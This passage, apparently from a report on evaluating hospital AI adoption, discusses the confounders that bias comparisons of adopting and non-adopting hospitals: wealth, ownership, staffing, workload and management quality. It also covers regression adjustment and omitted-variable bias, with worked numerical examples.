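In 2024, though, wealthier hospitals were only slightly more likely to be using generative AI. In Everson and colleagues' data, 34.9% of hospitals with margins in the top fifth used it, compared with 30.7% of the rest. The gap in plans to use it was larger, at 38.8% against 21.2%. Before adjustment, high-margin hospitals also seemed slower to act. Of the hospitals using or planning to use generative AI, 47% of the high-margin group had already started, compared with 59% of the others. After adjustment, high-margin hospitals were 5.9 percentage points more likely to have started. Ownership may explain this reversal, since only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals were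 using generative AI in 2024 but 51.4% planned to within a year, and for-profit hospitals may be over-represented among those with high margins.

By 2025 the link between hospital margins and AI use was clearer. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with margins in the top fifth were 13 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI and 11 points more likely to use generative AI, other traits being equal.

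In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, Yang and Graetz (2026) studied ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. They looked only at the 2,784 US hospitals that they identified as using Epic's records software, so differences between records vendors could not affect the result. By June 2025, 62.6% had adopted a scribe or were installing one. The median operating margin was 0.9% among adopters and −1.7% among non-adopters. After adjustment, adoption was 58% in the quarter of hospitals with the lowest margins and 68% in the quarter with the highest. Yang and Graetz counted a hospital as an adopter if its health system was one, so some adopters may not have had the tool on site.

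Whether hospitals that serve poor communities use AI less depends on how researchers measure poverty. Hospitals with the most Medicaid patients lagged slightly on generative AI in 2024. Richwine and colleagues found no such gap a year later, but they did find that hospitals in the most deprived areas were about 6 percentage points less likely to use either kind of AI. *AI Adoption in US Cancer Centers* summarises earlier research as finding less adoption in rural and disadvantaged places than in urban, wealthier ones.

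### The capacity to put AI to work

Hwang and colleagues analysed more than 3,500 US hospitals in *The Landscape of AI Implementation in US Hospitals* (*Nature Health*, 2026). The strongest predictor of adopting predictive AI was interoperability, the ability of a hospital's systems to share and combine data, according to Cytel's company blog post about the paper, *What a New Study on AI Adoption in US Hospitals* (2026). Hospitals in areas short of health workers were less likely to adopt.

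IT managers in Germany describe similar obstacles. *Perspective of Information Technology Decision Makers on Factors Influencing Adoption and Implementation*, a survey of 40 hospitals, found that the main barriers were a lack of money, staff, time and knowledge, and poor compatibility with existing systems. It found no differences in opinion by hospital size or ownership, but 40 hospitals are too few to rule them out.

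Capacity also includes how staff organise the day. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes the rollout of a prediction tool across a network of seven hospitals. Staff were meant to go over its predictions during daily progression rounds, in which the team reviews each patient's path to discharge. Three smaller hospitals that already ran standard rounds put the tool into most of their eligible units. By April 2023, six hospitals had fully integrated it in at least one unit, but the seventh, which had no regular rounds, had not. Predicting adoption from hospital size would have given the wrong order. A hospital that reviews every patient every day probably discharges people more promptly with or without a prediction, so a comparison of length of stay between these hospitals would attribute some of the benefit of the rounds to the tool. The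 next section discusses whether to treat such routines as a confounder or as part of what makes AI work.

### Would these hospitals do better without AI?

Nurse staffing has the strongest evidence of an effect on patients. Aiken, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, linked a survey of nurses at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals to the records of about 232,000 surgical patients. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of dying within 30 days, after adjusting for patient characteristics and the hospital's size, teaching status and technology. This is a correlation from a single period, and hospitals that hire more nurses may be better in other ways too, just as hospitals that adopt AI may be.

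Two later studies deal with this problem better. In *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (2011), Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues followed nearly 198,000 admissions at one academic hospital, so the hospital's wealth and reputation were the same for every patient. The risk of death rose by about 2% for each shift a patient spent on a unit that was at least eight nursing hours short of its target. In *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation* (2021), McHugh, Aiken and colleagues studied a law in Queensland, Australia, that set minimum staffing levels in some public hospitals. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the 27 hospitals under the law and did not change significantly in 28 comparison hospitals. Readmissions stayed level in the hospitals under the law and rose in the comparison hospitals. Because lawmakers, rather than the hospitals, decided who had to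 meet the standard, the result is much harder to explain by good hospitals hiring more nurses.

Yet nurse staffing may not be much of a confounder for AI. Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, included registered nurses per 1,000 inpatient days in their model of the 2025 survey. Hospitals in the top quarter for staffing were no more likely than others to use machine-learning models, other predictive models or generative AI. The estimated differences ranged from −0.8 to +1.2 points, each with a margin of error of about 6. The model adjusted for size, system membership and local income, so there may still be a gap before adjustment. But an analyst who has adjusted for those traits probably gains little by adding nurse staffing, however much it matters to patients.

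How strongly patient volume is linked to mortality depends on the treatment. Birkmeyer, Siewers and colleagues (2002), in *Hospital Volume and Surgical Mortality in the United States*, examined 2.5 million operations on patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. For removal of part of the pancreas, adjusted mortality was 16.3% in the hospitals that did it least often and 3.8% in those that did it most. For surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck, the figures were 1.7% and 1.5%. These correlations could partly reflect patients seeking out hospitals that were already good. In a study of AI, differences in volume between hospitals could therefore produce a large spurious effect on deaths after pancreatic surgery and almost none on deaths after carotid surgery.

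The effect of hospital finances on care is harder to study, because good care may also bring in patients and money. In *Merchants of Death*, Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using regulators' stress tests of US banks, which led some banks to lend less. Hospitals that borrowed from those banks lost access to credit for reasons unrelated to their care, and their risk-adjusted 30-day mortality and readmission rates then rose significantly. This is good evidence that hospital finances affect patients, although it concerns a loss of credit rather than a high operating margin.

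Electronic records may raise mortality at first and lower it later. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time To Mature*, used national data for 2008 to 2013. At the start, each electronic function a hospital had was associated with mortality 0.11 percentage points higher. Over the following years, each of those functions was associated with a fall in mortality of 0.09 points a year, and each newly added function with a fall of 0.21 points a year. If the pattern is causal, a hospital that digitised early could still have been improving because of its records system when it installed AI, and a before-and-after study would attribute that improvement to the AI. Fuller records also lower a hospital's ratio of observed to expected deaths even if care is no better, as the previous section explained.

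### From two links to an amount of bias

The formula can be used to estimate the bias from a single trait, such as being a major teaching hospital. *Association Between Teaching Status and Mortality in US Hospitals* (Burke, Frakt and colleagues, 2017) compared major teaching hospitals with others, using more than 21 million Medicare hospitalisations. After adjustment, 8.3% of patients at major teaching hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 9.5% at non-teaching hospitals. This is also a correlation, but if all of it were causal, g would be −1.2 points. Everson and colleagues' figures imply that about 10% of the hospitals using generative AI in 2024 were major teaching hospitals, against 4% of those not using it. The bias would then be 0.06 × (−1.2), or about −0.07 points, which is one death in roughly 1,400 patients. Although major teaching hospitals were twice as likely as non-teaching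 ones to use generative AI, the bias is small because they make up few of the hospitals in either group. It would be larger in a study that weighted hospitals by their number of patients.

System membership, by contrast, differs greatly between the groups. About 69% of US hospitals belonged to a system in 2024. With adoption rates of 86% in systems and 37% outside them, this implies that roughly 84% of hospitals using predictive AI were in systems, compared with 33% of those not using it. If membership lowered mortality by even half a percentage point, it would bias the comparison by about a quarter of a point. The evidence that it does so is weak. In *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (2020), Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues compared 246 hospitals before and after they were acquired with 1,986 that had no change of ownership. Acquisition had no significant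 effect on mortality or readmissions, and patients' ratings of their experience got slightly worse.

The best predictor of AI adoption is not necessarily an important confounder, so adjusting for system membership may not remove most of the bias. System hospitals still differ from independent ones in size, location and finances, and a raw comparison includes those differences.

### Ownership and market power

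Friebel and colleagues estimated the probability that a hospital had fully integrated at least one AI tool in 2024, adjusting for size, teaching status, location and market concentration. It was 33.3% for hospitals owned by private equity firms, 32.4% for non-profit hospitals (a group that includes government ones) and 8.8% for other for-profit hospitals. Investor-owned hospitals therefore had no clear overall lead, which might be expected if wealth were the main driver of adoption.

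The researchers suggest that access to capital could explain part of this, since private equity firms and large non-profits can both raise money. But the for-profit figures cover only the 70 private-equity and 105 other for-profit hospitals that answered the AI questions, and 9 of the 105 had adopted AI. Many of these hospitals also belong to the same chains, where one head office may decide for dozens of hospitals. When Friebel and colleagues allowed for this and for regional differences, the gap between the two kinds of for-profit owner was 19.6 points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to 42.1. The gap shrank to 9.4 points when they excluded hospitals that private equity firms had formerly owned.

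The gap between for-profit and non-profit hospitals also depends on the type of tool. ONC found that 69% of for-profit hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, 11 points below non-profits. For AI scribes, Yang and Graetz estimated adoption, after adjustment, at 29% among for-profits and 70% among non-profits. A researcher studying generative AI with 2024 data would therefore classify almost all for-profit hospitals as non-adopters. If those hospitals carried out their plans to adopt it, they would make up a large share of adopters a year later.

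Hospital ownership is associated with patient outcomes. Devereaux, Choi and colleagues (2002) pooled 15 observational studies of private US hospitals and found a 2% higher risk of death in for-profit than in non-profit hospitals. In *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition*, Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 51 hospitals acquired by private equity firms with 259 similar ones. Complications such as falls and infections rose by about 25% in the acquired hospitals relative to the comparison group. A study of AI and patient safety could therefore make AI look dangerous if the adopters included private-equity hospitals and the non-adopters included other for-profits.

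Chen and Yan expected hospitals in concentrated markets to use less AI because they face less pressure to compete. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squared market shares of the hospitals in a region and multiplies by 10,000. A region with four equal hospitals scores 2,500, and one with twenty equal hospitals scores 500. In the raw data, hospitals in the most concentrated markets were about 10 percentage points less likely to use non-machine-learning predictive models both inside and outside the health record. After adjustment, the gap was about 3 percentage points and no longer statistically significant.

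In one result, however, hospitals in concentrated markets were 6.7 percentage points more likely to use generative AI in both settings. The interval runs from 0.2 to 13.2, and the difference for use in either setting was only 0.2 points. With this many comparisons and no correction for them, one marginal result could easily be due to chance. Market concentration therefore seems unlikely to be a confounder once an analyst adjusts for system membership, which added 31 to 40 points to the likelihood of use in the same models.

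### When the bias runs the other way

The evidence so far suggests that adopters will look better than they deserve, but some hospitals buy AI because they are under strain. Yang and Graetz measured workload as outpatient visits plus inpatient days, divided by the number of employees. Adjusted scribe adoption was 62% in the least busy quarter of hospitals and 73% in the busiest. It was 64% in hospitals that qualify for extra federal payments because they treat many low-income patients, compared with 58% in other hospitals. In the 2025 survey, hospitals with the heaviest burden of unpaid care were about 4 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI.

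If overstretched staff make more mistakes, this pattern would hide some of a scribe's benefit. The size of this bias is uncertain because the workload measure counts every employee and every outpatient visit, not the number of patients per ward nurse. Wealth and workload can also bias the same study in opposite directions. If adopters' greater wealth makes AI look half a point better and their heavier workload makes it look half a point worse, the two errors cancel, and the analyst gets the right answer without adjusting for either.

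There is less evidence that poor clinical results lead hospitals to buy AI. At RWJBarnabas, leaders studied their mortality figures and decided to improve them, the sort of decision that would produce this bias. National surveys can't show how common such decisions are because, as Chen and Yan point out, they don't record why hospitals use AI. An analyst can check for the bias by comparing adopters' mortality with other hospitals' in the years before adoption.

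Referral centres are a separate problem because they accept patients whom other hospitals cannot treat, and those patients are more likely to die wherever they go. Suppose a local hospital treats 1,000 ordinary patients, of whom 5% die, and sends its severe cases to a referral centre. The centre treats 1,000 ordinary patients of its own, of whom 4.5% die, and 200 severe cases, of whom 18% die, compared with the 20% who would have died at the local hospital. The centre gives better care to both kinds of patient, but its overall mortality is (45 + 36) / 1,200 = 6.75%, compared with 5% at the local hospital. If the centre has AI and the local hospital does not, AI seems to raise mortality.

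Risk adjustment should correct for this, as far as the records capture how ill the patients are. The problem is also smaller for some outcomes than the example suggests. Burke and colleagues found lower 30-day mortality at major teaching hospitals than at non-teaching hospitals even before adjustment (8.1% against 9.6%). But Joynt and Jha (2013), in *Characteristics of Hospitals Receiving Penalties Under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, found that large hospitals, major teaching hospitals and those serving many poor patients were more likely than others to receive heavy Medicare penalties for readmissions. A comparison in which the AI users are teaching hospitals could therefore make AI look good for mortality and bad for readmissions, without the AI affecting either.

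Another bias may arise if cautious hospitals wait longer to adopt AI. In Everson and colleagues' adjusted analysis, hospitals that checked most or all of their predictive models for accuracy and bias, and monitored them after launch, were 12 percentage points less likely to be already using generative AI, rather than planning to, than hospitals that did only one of these. If hospitals that test their software thoroughly are also careful with patients, some of the best hospitals were in the "no AI" group in 2024, and a comparison for that year would make generative AI look worse than it was.

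The table brings together the two links for each trait. The last column gives the direction in which an unadjusted comparison would probably err.

| Confounder | Usual measure | Link to adoption | Link to outcomes without AI | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Operating margin | Top fifth 13 points likelier to use predictive AI (2025, adjusted) | Loss of credit raised mortality and readmissions (natural experiment) | AI looks better |
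| System membership | Member of a multi-hospital system | Predictive AI at 86% of members, 37% of independents (2024) | No significant change in mortality after acquisition | Small from membership itself |
| Size and volume | Beds, admissions, operations per year | Predictive AI at 96% of large and 59% of small hospitals (2024) | Far fewer deaths after some complex surgery, little difference for other operations (correlation) | AI looks better, mainly for complex surgery |
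| Teaching and referral role | Teaching status, transfers received | 54% of major teaching and 26% of non-teaching hospitals used generative AI (2024) | Lower mortality, heavier readmission penalties (correlation) | AI looks better on mortality and worse on readmissions, or worse on both if adjustment misses severity |
| Nurse staffing | Registered nurses per 1,000 inpatient days | None found (2025, adjusted) | More nurses, fewer deaths (staffing law in Queensland) | Small after adjustment for other traits |
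| Workload | Visits and inpatient days per employee | Scribes at 73% of the busiest and 62% of the least busy quarter (2025, adjusted) | Probably worse results, judging from studies of nurses' patient loads | AI looks worse |
| IT capacity | Records vendor, data exchange | Predictive AI at 90% of Epic hospitals, 50% of others (2024) | Falling mortality as systems mature (correlation), and fuller records | AI looks better |
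| Low-income patients | Medicaid share, area deprivation, unpaid care | Lower in deprived areas, slightly higher for predictive AI where unpaid care is heavy (2025, adjusted) | Heavier readmission penalties (correlation) | Either direction, depending on the measure |
| Ownership | Non-profit, private equity, other for-profit | 32%, 33% and 9% had fully integrated a tool (2024, adjusted) | Slightly higher mortality in for-profits, more complications after private equity purchase (observational) | AI looks better against other for-profits, worse if many adopters are private-equity hospitals |

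## Is good management a confounder, or part of what makes AI work?

None of the confounders discussed so far measures how well a hospital is run. Good managers may buy AI sooner, and their patients may be less likely to die even without it, which would make management another confounder. But good managers may also be the reason a tool works, and adjusting for management can then answer the wrong question. The daily rounds in the seven-hospital network, for example, could be a confounder or part of what made the AI work.

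### How researchers score management

Managers' own ratings are not a useful measure of management quality. K. John McConnell, whose group surveyed US cardiac units, told Ryan (2013) that almost every manager rated their own unit 8 or 9 out of 10 (*The Science of Management and The Art of Medicine*).

The World Management Survey, a research project, instead scores manufacturers, schools and hospitals on specific management practices. In *Healthy Business?*, Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2017) used the hospital version in nine countries. A trained interviewer telephones a senior manager in a hospital's cardiology or orthopaedics department and scores 20 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Four concern operations, five monitoring, five targets and six staff management. The hospital's score is the average of the 20.

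To score performance monitoring, for instance, the interviewer asks how the manager tracks performance and what performance data a visitor would see on the ward. A hospital scores 1 if its tracking is haphazard and its measures do not show directly whether it is meeting its objectives. It scores 5 if it tracks performance continuously and shares the results with all staff through a range of visual displays. Interviewers know nothing beforehand about the hospital's results and do not tell managers in advance that they will score the answers. In 70% of interviews, a second interviewer listened in and also scored the answers.

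The average US hospital scored 3.0, the highest of the nine countries. But only 21% of eligible US hospitals took part, and a cardiology score may poorly reflect management in the emergency department that will use a sepsis alert. McConnell told Ryan that most of the cardiac units had standard protocols but few checked how often staff followed them. A hospital has the same weakness if it installs an alert and never checks whether anyone responds to it.

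### Do better-managed hospitals have better results?

McConnell, Lindrooth and colleagues, in *Management practices and the quality of care in cardiac units* (2013), scored 597 US cardiac units on 18 management practices. Units with higher scores had lower 30-day mortality after heart attacks and did better on all six measures of the care patients received, but scores were not significantly linked to readmissions. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in 478 hospitals from several countries. A management score one standard deviation higher was associated with a heart-attack death rate about 0.2 standard deviations lower, and adjusting for hospital size, ownership and location barely changed this. Bloom and colleagues present the result as a correlation.

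In *How Does Management Matter for Hospital Performance?*, a study of Chinese hospitals, heart-attack mortality was 0.56 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in management score, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.11. The interval barely excludes zero. Only four of the study's 13 outcomes were significantly linked to the score, and mortality from heart failure and after heart bypass surgery were not among them.

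An early working paper on English hospitals by Bloom, Propper and colleagues comes closer to showing cause. They used local political competition to predict how many hospitals an area had, reasoning that politicians avoid closing hospitals in closely fought seats. One extra rival hospital nearby raised a hospital's management score by a third of a standard deviation and cut its heart-attack deaths by 10.7%. Competition may also save lives in ways unrelated to management, so the whole 10.7% can't be credited to management.

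### Do better-managed organisations adopt AI sooner?

The best evidence comes from outside hospitals. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, compared UK firms' management scores in 2020 with their use of AI in 2023. Roughly a third of the sample used AI. After adjustment for size, industry, age, region and productivity, firms that scored one standard deviation higher were about 4 percentage points more likely to use it. Tracking performance indicators and setting targets predicted AI use most strongly. The scores did not predict the use of robots or specialised software, so well-run firms were not just adopting more of every technology. The sample excluded the public sector and firms that considered AI irrelevant to their business.

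Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) analysed a wider set of firms and estimated that an otherwise average firm had a 2% chance of using AI if its management score was at the 10th percentile and a 10% chance if it was at the 90th. Better-managed firms were also more likely to carry out their plans to adopt AI. Among firms that intended to adopt it in 2024, 48% of those in the top tenth for management did so, compared with 17% of those in the second-lowest tenth.

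The closest evidence from hospitals concerns electronic health records. *Leveraging EHRs to Improve Hospital Performance* (Adler-Milstein, Scott and Jha, 2014) combined World Management Survey interviews with AHA and Medicare data for 191 US hospitals. Hospitals with at least a basic electronic record had an average management score of 3.18, against 2.99 for the others. Only about 23 hospitals had such a record, and the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

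These figures allow a rough estimate of the bias. Because management is measured as a score, the gap between adopters' and non-adopters' average scores replaces p1 − p0 in the formula for selection bias. The gap was about 0.15 standard deviations among the UK firms and 0.35 among the US hospitals. Multiplying it by the Chinese estimate of 0.56 points gives a bias of 0.08 to 0.19 points, so an AI tool that did nothing would appear to prevent one or two deaths per thousand heart-attack patients. The estimate mixes countries and industries. It is also probably too low, because a score from one telephone call is a noisy measure of management and noise weakens its link with mortality.

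### Management as a confounder

If good managers buy AI and also reduce deaths by other means, an analyst should adjust for management. The analyst can then estimate what AI added compared with equally well-run hospitals without it.

Most US researchers cannot make this adjustment because the AHA surveys and Medicare data contain no management score. Aydin and colleagues, for example, could not have included one for their 2,979 hospitals. The Census Bureau working paper *Developing Content for the Management and Organizational Practices Survey-Hospitals (MOPS-HP)* stated in 2021 that no nationally representative data on US hospitals' management practices existed. The Bureau then surveyed about 3,200 hospitals on their practices in 2019 and 2020, but it released only national and regional figures (Census Bureau, 2023), which researchers cannot match to individual hospitals. The survey has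 been run only once so far, according to the Census Bureau's *About the Management and Organizational Practices Survey*.

Analysts can use proxies for management instead. Size is the easiest to obtain, and Bloom and colleagues found that larger hospitals tend to have higher management scores. But good management may also make a hospital larger. *Modern Management Practices and Hospital Admissions* (2016) links a one-standard-deviation higher score to 8% more heart-attack admissions, partly because patients seem to respond to reputation. Adjusting for size also doesn't distinguish a well-run small hospital from a badly run one. Operating margin is an imperfect proxy too, since a hospital can be rich because of its location.

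Staff surveys measure management more directly. Salehnejad, Ali and Proudlove (2022), in *The impact of management practices on relative patient mortality*, built a management measure from the staff survey of England's National Health Service (NHS) and found that it was associated with mortality across all the country's non-specialist acute hospital trusts over five years. However, staff who are overworked or who see many patients die may rate their managers harshly, so poor results could lower the management score as well as result from poor management. A new AI system could also change staff's answers, which is a reason to use only surveys from before it was introduced.

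Salehnejad and colleagues also found that trusts with high or low mortality tended to stay that way. If management is similarly slow to change, comparing each hospital with its own past removes much of the confounding without a management score. A later section covers this approach.

### Management as an effect modifier

Good management may be an effect modifier, a factor that changes how much AI helps, just as a rapid-response team changes how much an overnight alert helps.

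Adler-Milstein and colleagues found this pattern for electronic records. On average, having them made no difference to how long heart-attack patients stayed in hospital. But in hospitals with a management score of 2, the estimated stay was 6.9 days with electronic records and 5.0 days without them. At a score of 4, it was 3.7 days with them and 4.7 without. Records went with shorter stays only above a score of about 3.3, slightly higher than the sample average of 3.0. Payments per patient followed the same pattern, while the result for mortality was unclear (p = 0.37). Few hospitals used electronic records, so the exact figures are uncertain.

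Suppose an AI tool lowers mortality by two percentage points in well-managed hospitals and has no effect in others. Without the tool, 10% of patients die in well-managed hospitals and 13% in the others. Of 100 hospitals that adopt the tool, 70 are well managed, compared with 30 of 100 that don't.

| | Mortality without AI | Mortality with AI | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-managed hospitals | 10% | 8% | 70 | 30 |
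| Other hospitals | 13% | 13% | 30 | 70 |
| Observed average mortality | | | 9.5% | 12.1% |

Observed mortality is 2.6 points lower in the adopters. AI accounts for 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points of this. The remaining 1.2 points are selection bias, because adopters would have had lower mortality even without AI, averaging 10.9%. Extending the tool to the non-adopters would lower their mortality by an average of 0.6 points (0.3 × 2). A non-adopter that expected to gain the full 2.6 points would therefore overestimate the average benefit for hospitals like it more than fourfold. Even a study that removed all the selection bias would give 1.4 points, more than double that average benefit.

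The effect on adopters also depends on how widely the tool has been adopted. If the 100 non-adopters bought it too, the average effect on adopters would fall from 1.4 points to 1.0, even though the software and each hospital's use of it had stayed the same.

Adding management to a regression as an ordinary control removes the selection bias but assumes that AI helps every hospital equally. With these numbers, it gives a single effect of 1.0 point, which is true of neither adopters nor non-adopters, nor of any individual hospital. A better model lets the effect vary:

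Y = a + b·AI + c·M + d·(AI × M)

Here Y is mortality, AI is 1 for adopters and 0 for non-adopters, and M is 1 for well-managed hospitals and 0 for others. In the example, a = 13, b = 0, c = −3 and d = −2. AI changes mortality by b in poorly managed hospitals and by b + d in well-managed ones, so a hospital that knows how well it is run can tell which effect applies to it. Estimating both effects requires a management score, just as adjusting for a confounder does, and enough adopters among both well-managed and poorly managed hospitals.

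### Management as a component of the intervention

Hospitals sometimes get better management along with the software. At the Royal Berkshire and RWJBarnabas, staff training came with the tool, so it was part of what the hospitals adopted.

Whether a practice is part of the intervention depends on when it started and why. In the seven-hospital network, daily rounds that began before the prediction tool was introduced could be a confounder, an effect modifier or both. If a hospital had started rounds to use the tool, the rounds would be part of the intervention.

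Adjusting for a component of an AI programme is harmful if the aim is to measure what the whole programme did. Suppose the training that comes with a tool raises a hospital's management score from 3.0 to 3.5 and saves one patient in a hundred, while the software itself saves nobody. An analyst who compares the hospital with non-adopters that scored 3.0 before the rollout finds the full benefit of one patient in a hundred. An analyst who matches on scores after the rollout compares it with non-adopters at 3.5 and finds no benefit, because matching has removed the effect of the better management. Finding no benefit would be correct for the software alone, but only if hospitals with the same score did not differ in any other way that affects mortality.

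Coyle and colleagues found that more types of management practice were linked to AI use when they used management scores from 2023, the year in which they measured AI use, than when they used scores from 2020. They suggest that adopting AI may itself have improved some practices.

In many rollouts, the effect of the AI software cannot be separated from the effects of the changes that come with it. If every hospital that adopts the software retrains its staff and no other hospital does, the data contain no hospital with the training but not the software. Statistical adjustment cannot solve this, so the study can only estimate the combined effect of the software and training.

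### Can the software's own effect be isolated?

Some clinicians think it is a mistake to try to separate AI's effect from its management. In *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* (2026), Maw, Pandita and Burden argue that AI's effect on hospital care will depend on how well hospitals implement it, not on how many clinicians use it. They cite a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which a language model outperformed clinicians at diagnosis, but clinicians who had the model's help did no better than those without it. In another trial, by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who received training and a planned way of working with the AI became markedly more accurate. An estimate of AI's effect that ignored these arrangements would not predict what happens on a ward.

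Maw and colleagues also blame the harms of electronic records largely on design and implementation rather than on the technology's potential. That may be right, but if analysts credit a tool when results improve and blame the implementation when they do not, no result can count against the tool.

Buyers have a practical reason to ask how much the software itself contributes. If the round-the-clock rapid response teams at RWJBarnabas saved most of the lives, a hospital with little money should hire such a team before it buys a software licence. To measure the software's contribution, researchers would need a comparison group with the same training and staffing but no software, and none of the before-and-after studies described earlier had one. The study of patients near the index's alert threshold comes closest, but it shows only what the alert added at a hospital that already had staff ready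 to respond.

Even an ideal experiment would not produce a single figure for the software's effect. Suppose management reform could lower mortality from 13% to 10% in the 70 poorly managed hospitals among the example's 100 non-adopters. The AI itself would lower average mortality across all 100 by 0.6 points if they adopted it before the reform, but by 2 points if they adopted it afterwards. A study that reports either figure should therefore also report how well its hospitals were run before they adopted the software.

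## How far can regression adjustment go?

Most studies that compare hospitals with and without AI use regression to deal with selection bias. The analyst lists the ways adopters might differ from non-adopters, adjusts for them in an equation and reports the gap in outcomes that remains. This can work well, but only for differences that the analyst thought of and measured properly.

### What "controlling for" means

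The simplest model with a control is

Y = a + b·A + c·X + error

where Y is a hospital's outcome, A is 1 for adopters and 0 for non-adopters, and X is a characteristic to hold constant, such as size. The error term stands for everything else that affects the outcome. The software picks the values of a, b and c that make the total of the squared errors as small as possible, and b is then the average gap between adopters and non-adopters with the same X. It equals the effect of AI only if nothing in the error term differs systematically between the two groups.

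In the first example of 200 hospitals, let X be 1 for well-resourced hospitals and 0 for poorly resourced ones. The regression gives a = 14, c = −4 and b = 0, and this b is correct because AI had no effect in that example. Without X, the regression gives b = −2.4.

A different calculation gives the same b and shows which hospitals the estimate depends on most. Well-resourced hospitals adopt AI 80% of the time, so an adopter among them is 0.2 above its expected value and a non-adopter is 0.8 below. Poorly resourced hospitals adopt it 20% of the time, so an adopter is 0.8 above and a non-adopter is 0.2 below. If the analyst also subtracts the expected mortality for each hospital's resource level from its actual mortality, then regresses the mortality differences on the adoption differences, the slope is b. The 20 well-resourced hospitals that did not adopt AI and the 20 poorly resourced ones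 that did have the most influence on b, because their adoption differences are the largest.

So a regression depends on hospitals whose adoption decisions were unusual for their resources, and it matters why they made them. Suppose the 20 poorly resourced adopters had unusually energetic managers, who had already brought mortality down to 12% before they bought the AI. Mortality is now 2 points lower for adopters than for non-adopters among poorly resourced hospitals, and the same for both among well-resourced ones. The regression averages the two differences and gives b = −1, although the AI still has no effect.

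The average doesn't always count every hospital equally. The weight of each group of similar hospitals is its number of hospitals multiplied by its share of adopters and its share of non-adopters. In 2024, 96% of large hospitals and 59% of small ones used predictive AI. In a regression that controls only for those size groups, each large hospital would have a weight of 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.038 and each small one 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242, or about six times as much. If the AI helps large hospitals more, the coefficient would mostly reflect its smaller benefit to small hospitals.

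### The formula for what is left out

Now suppose that another factor, U, affects the outcome, and the analyst has no data on it. The true model is

Y = a + b·A + c·X + g·U + error

where g is the effect of U on the outcome. Let d be the difference in U between adopters and non-adopters that have the same X. A regression without U then gives, on average,

estimated b = true b + g × d

and the second term is omitted-variable bias: the effect of the missing factor on the outcome times its imbalance between the groups. With no controls at all, d is simply p1 − p0, and the formula is the one for selection bias given earlier, which came to −4 × 0.6 = −2.4 points for resources in the 200-hospital example.

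A control reduces bias by shrinking d. It helps with a missing factor only to the extent that it is a proxy for that factor, and imperfect proxies help less than one might expect. Suppose the analyst can't measure resources but knows which hospitals are large, and size matches resources three times out of four: 75 of the well-resourced hospitals are large and 75 of the poorly resourced ones are small. Among the large hospitals, 60 of 65 adopters (92%) are well resourced, compared with 15 of 35 non-adopters (43%), a difference of 0.49. The difference is the same among the small hospitals. The bias after controlling for size is therefore −4 × 0.49, or about −2.0 points, which means the control has removed less than a fifth of the original bias. Even a proxy that was right nine times out of ten would leave a bias of 1.1 points.

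The estimate moved only from −2.4 to −2.0 because the control for hospital size was weak. An analyst who saw this small change might wrongly report that the finding was "robust to controlling for hospital size".

Adding a good control can also make the estimate worse. If the biases from adopters' greater wealth and heavier workloads cancel, an analyst who adjusts for wealth alone removes one bias and leaves the other.

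### What 2,979 hospitals can tell us

The 2022 survey study by Aydin and colleagues is a good case to examine because they reported its regressions in full. They fitted the same model to the logarithm of each of 16 outcomes, using the 0-to-1 AI score and the single bed-size control described earlier.

The coefficient for adjusted admissions, which count outpatient work as well as inpatient stays, is 0.682. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a hospital with all five uses would have about 98% more adjusted admissions than a hospital in the same size category with none (e^0.682 ≈ 1.98). Each additional use would correspond to about 15% more.

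The other coefficients allow a check on whether staffing and workflow software could do that. At full adoption, inpatient admissions are 63% higher, but the number of patients in beds on an average day is only 9% higher. Together, these figures imply that stays are about a third shorter, which would take roughly two days off the sample's average of about six. This would be an extraordinary result for software that mostly forecasts demand and plans shifts.

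A difference in the type of hospital is a much more likely explanation. The study excluded hospitals only for missing data, and the AHA survey covers psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals as well as general ones. The totals also include any nursing home attached to the hospital. These facilities have many patient days and few admissions, so if they used less AI in 2022, adopters would seem to admit far more patients and discharge them far sooner. The lowest number of inpatient admissions in the sample is two in a year. On a logarithmic scale, a few hospitals with so few admissions can change the estimate a lot.

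The control for hospital size also has weaknesses. The model's fit statistics show that size category entered the model as a single number from 1 to 8, so each step up has to multiply admissions by the same factor. But the typical number of beds roughly doubles from one category to the next among smaller hospitals and rises by only about 30% from the sixth category to the seventh. The top category, 500 or more beds, includes a hospital with 2,292 inpatients on an average day.

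The outcomes labelled "operational efficiency" are all volumes. Efficiency would be output relative to cost. A reader can calculate this from the published results, because the models for expenses and volumes include all 2,979 hospitals, and subtracting one logarithmic coefficient from another gives the coefficient for the ratio. At full adoption, total expenses are 62% higher and adjusted admissions are 98% higher, so the cost per adjusted admission is about 18% lower. Adjusted patient days are only 34% higher, so the cost per adjusted patient day is about 21% higher. The same regressions could therefore be used to claim that AI makes hospitals cheaper or that it makes them more expensive, but neither figure is likely to measure the effect of AI.

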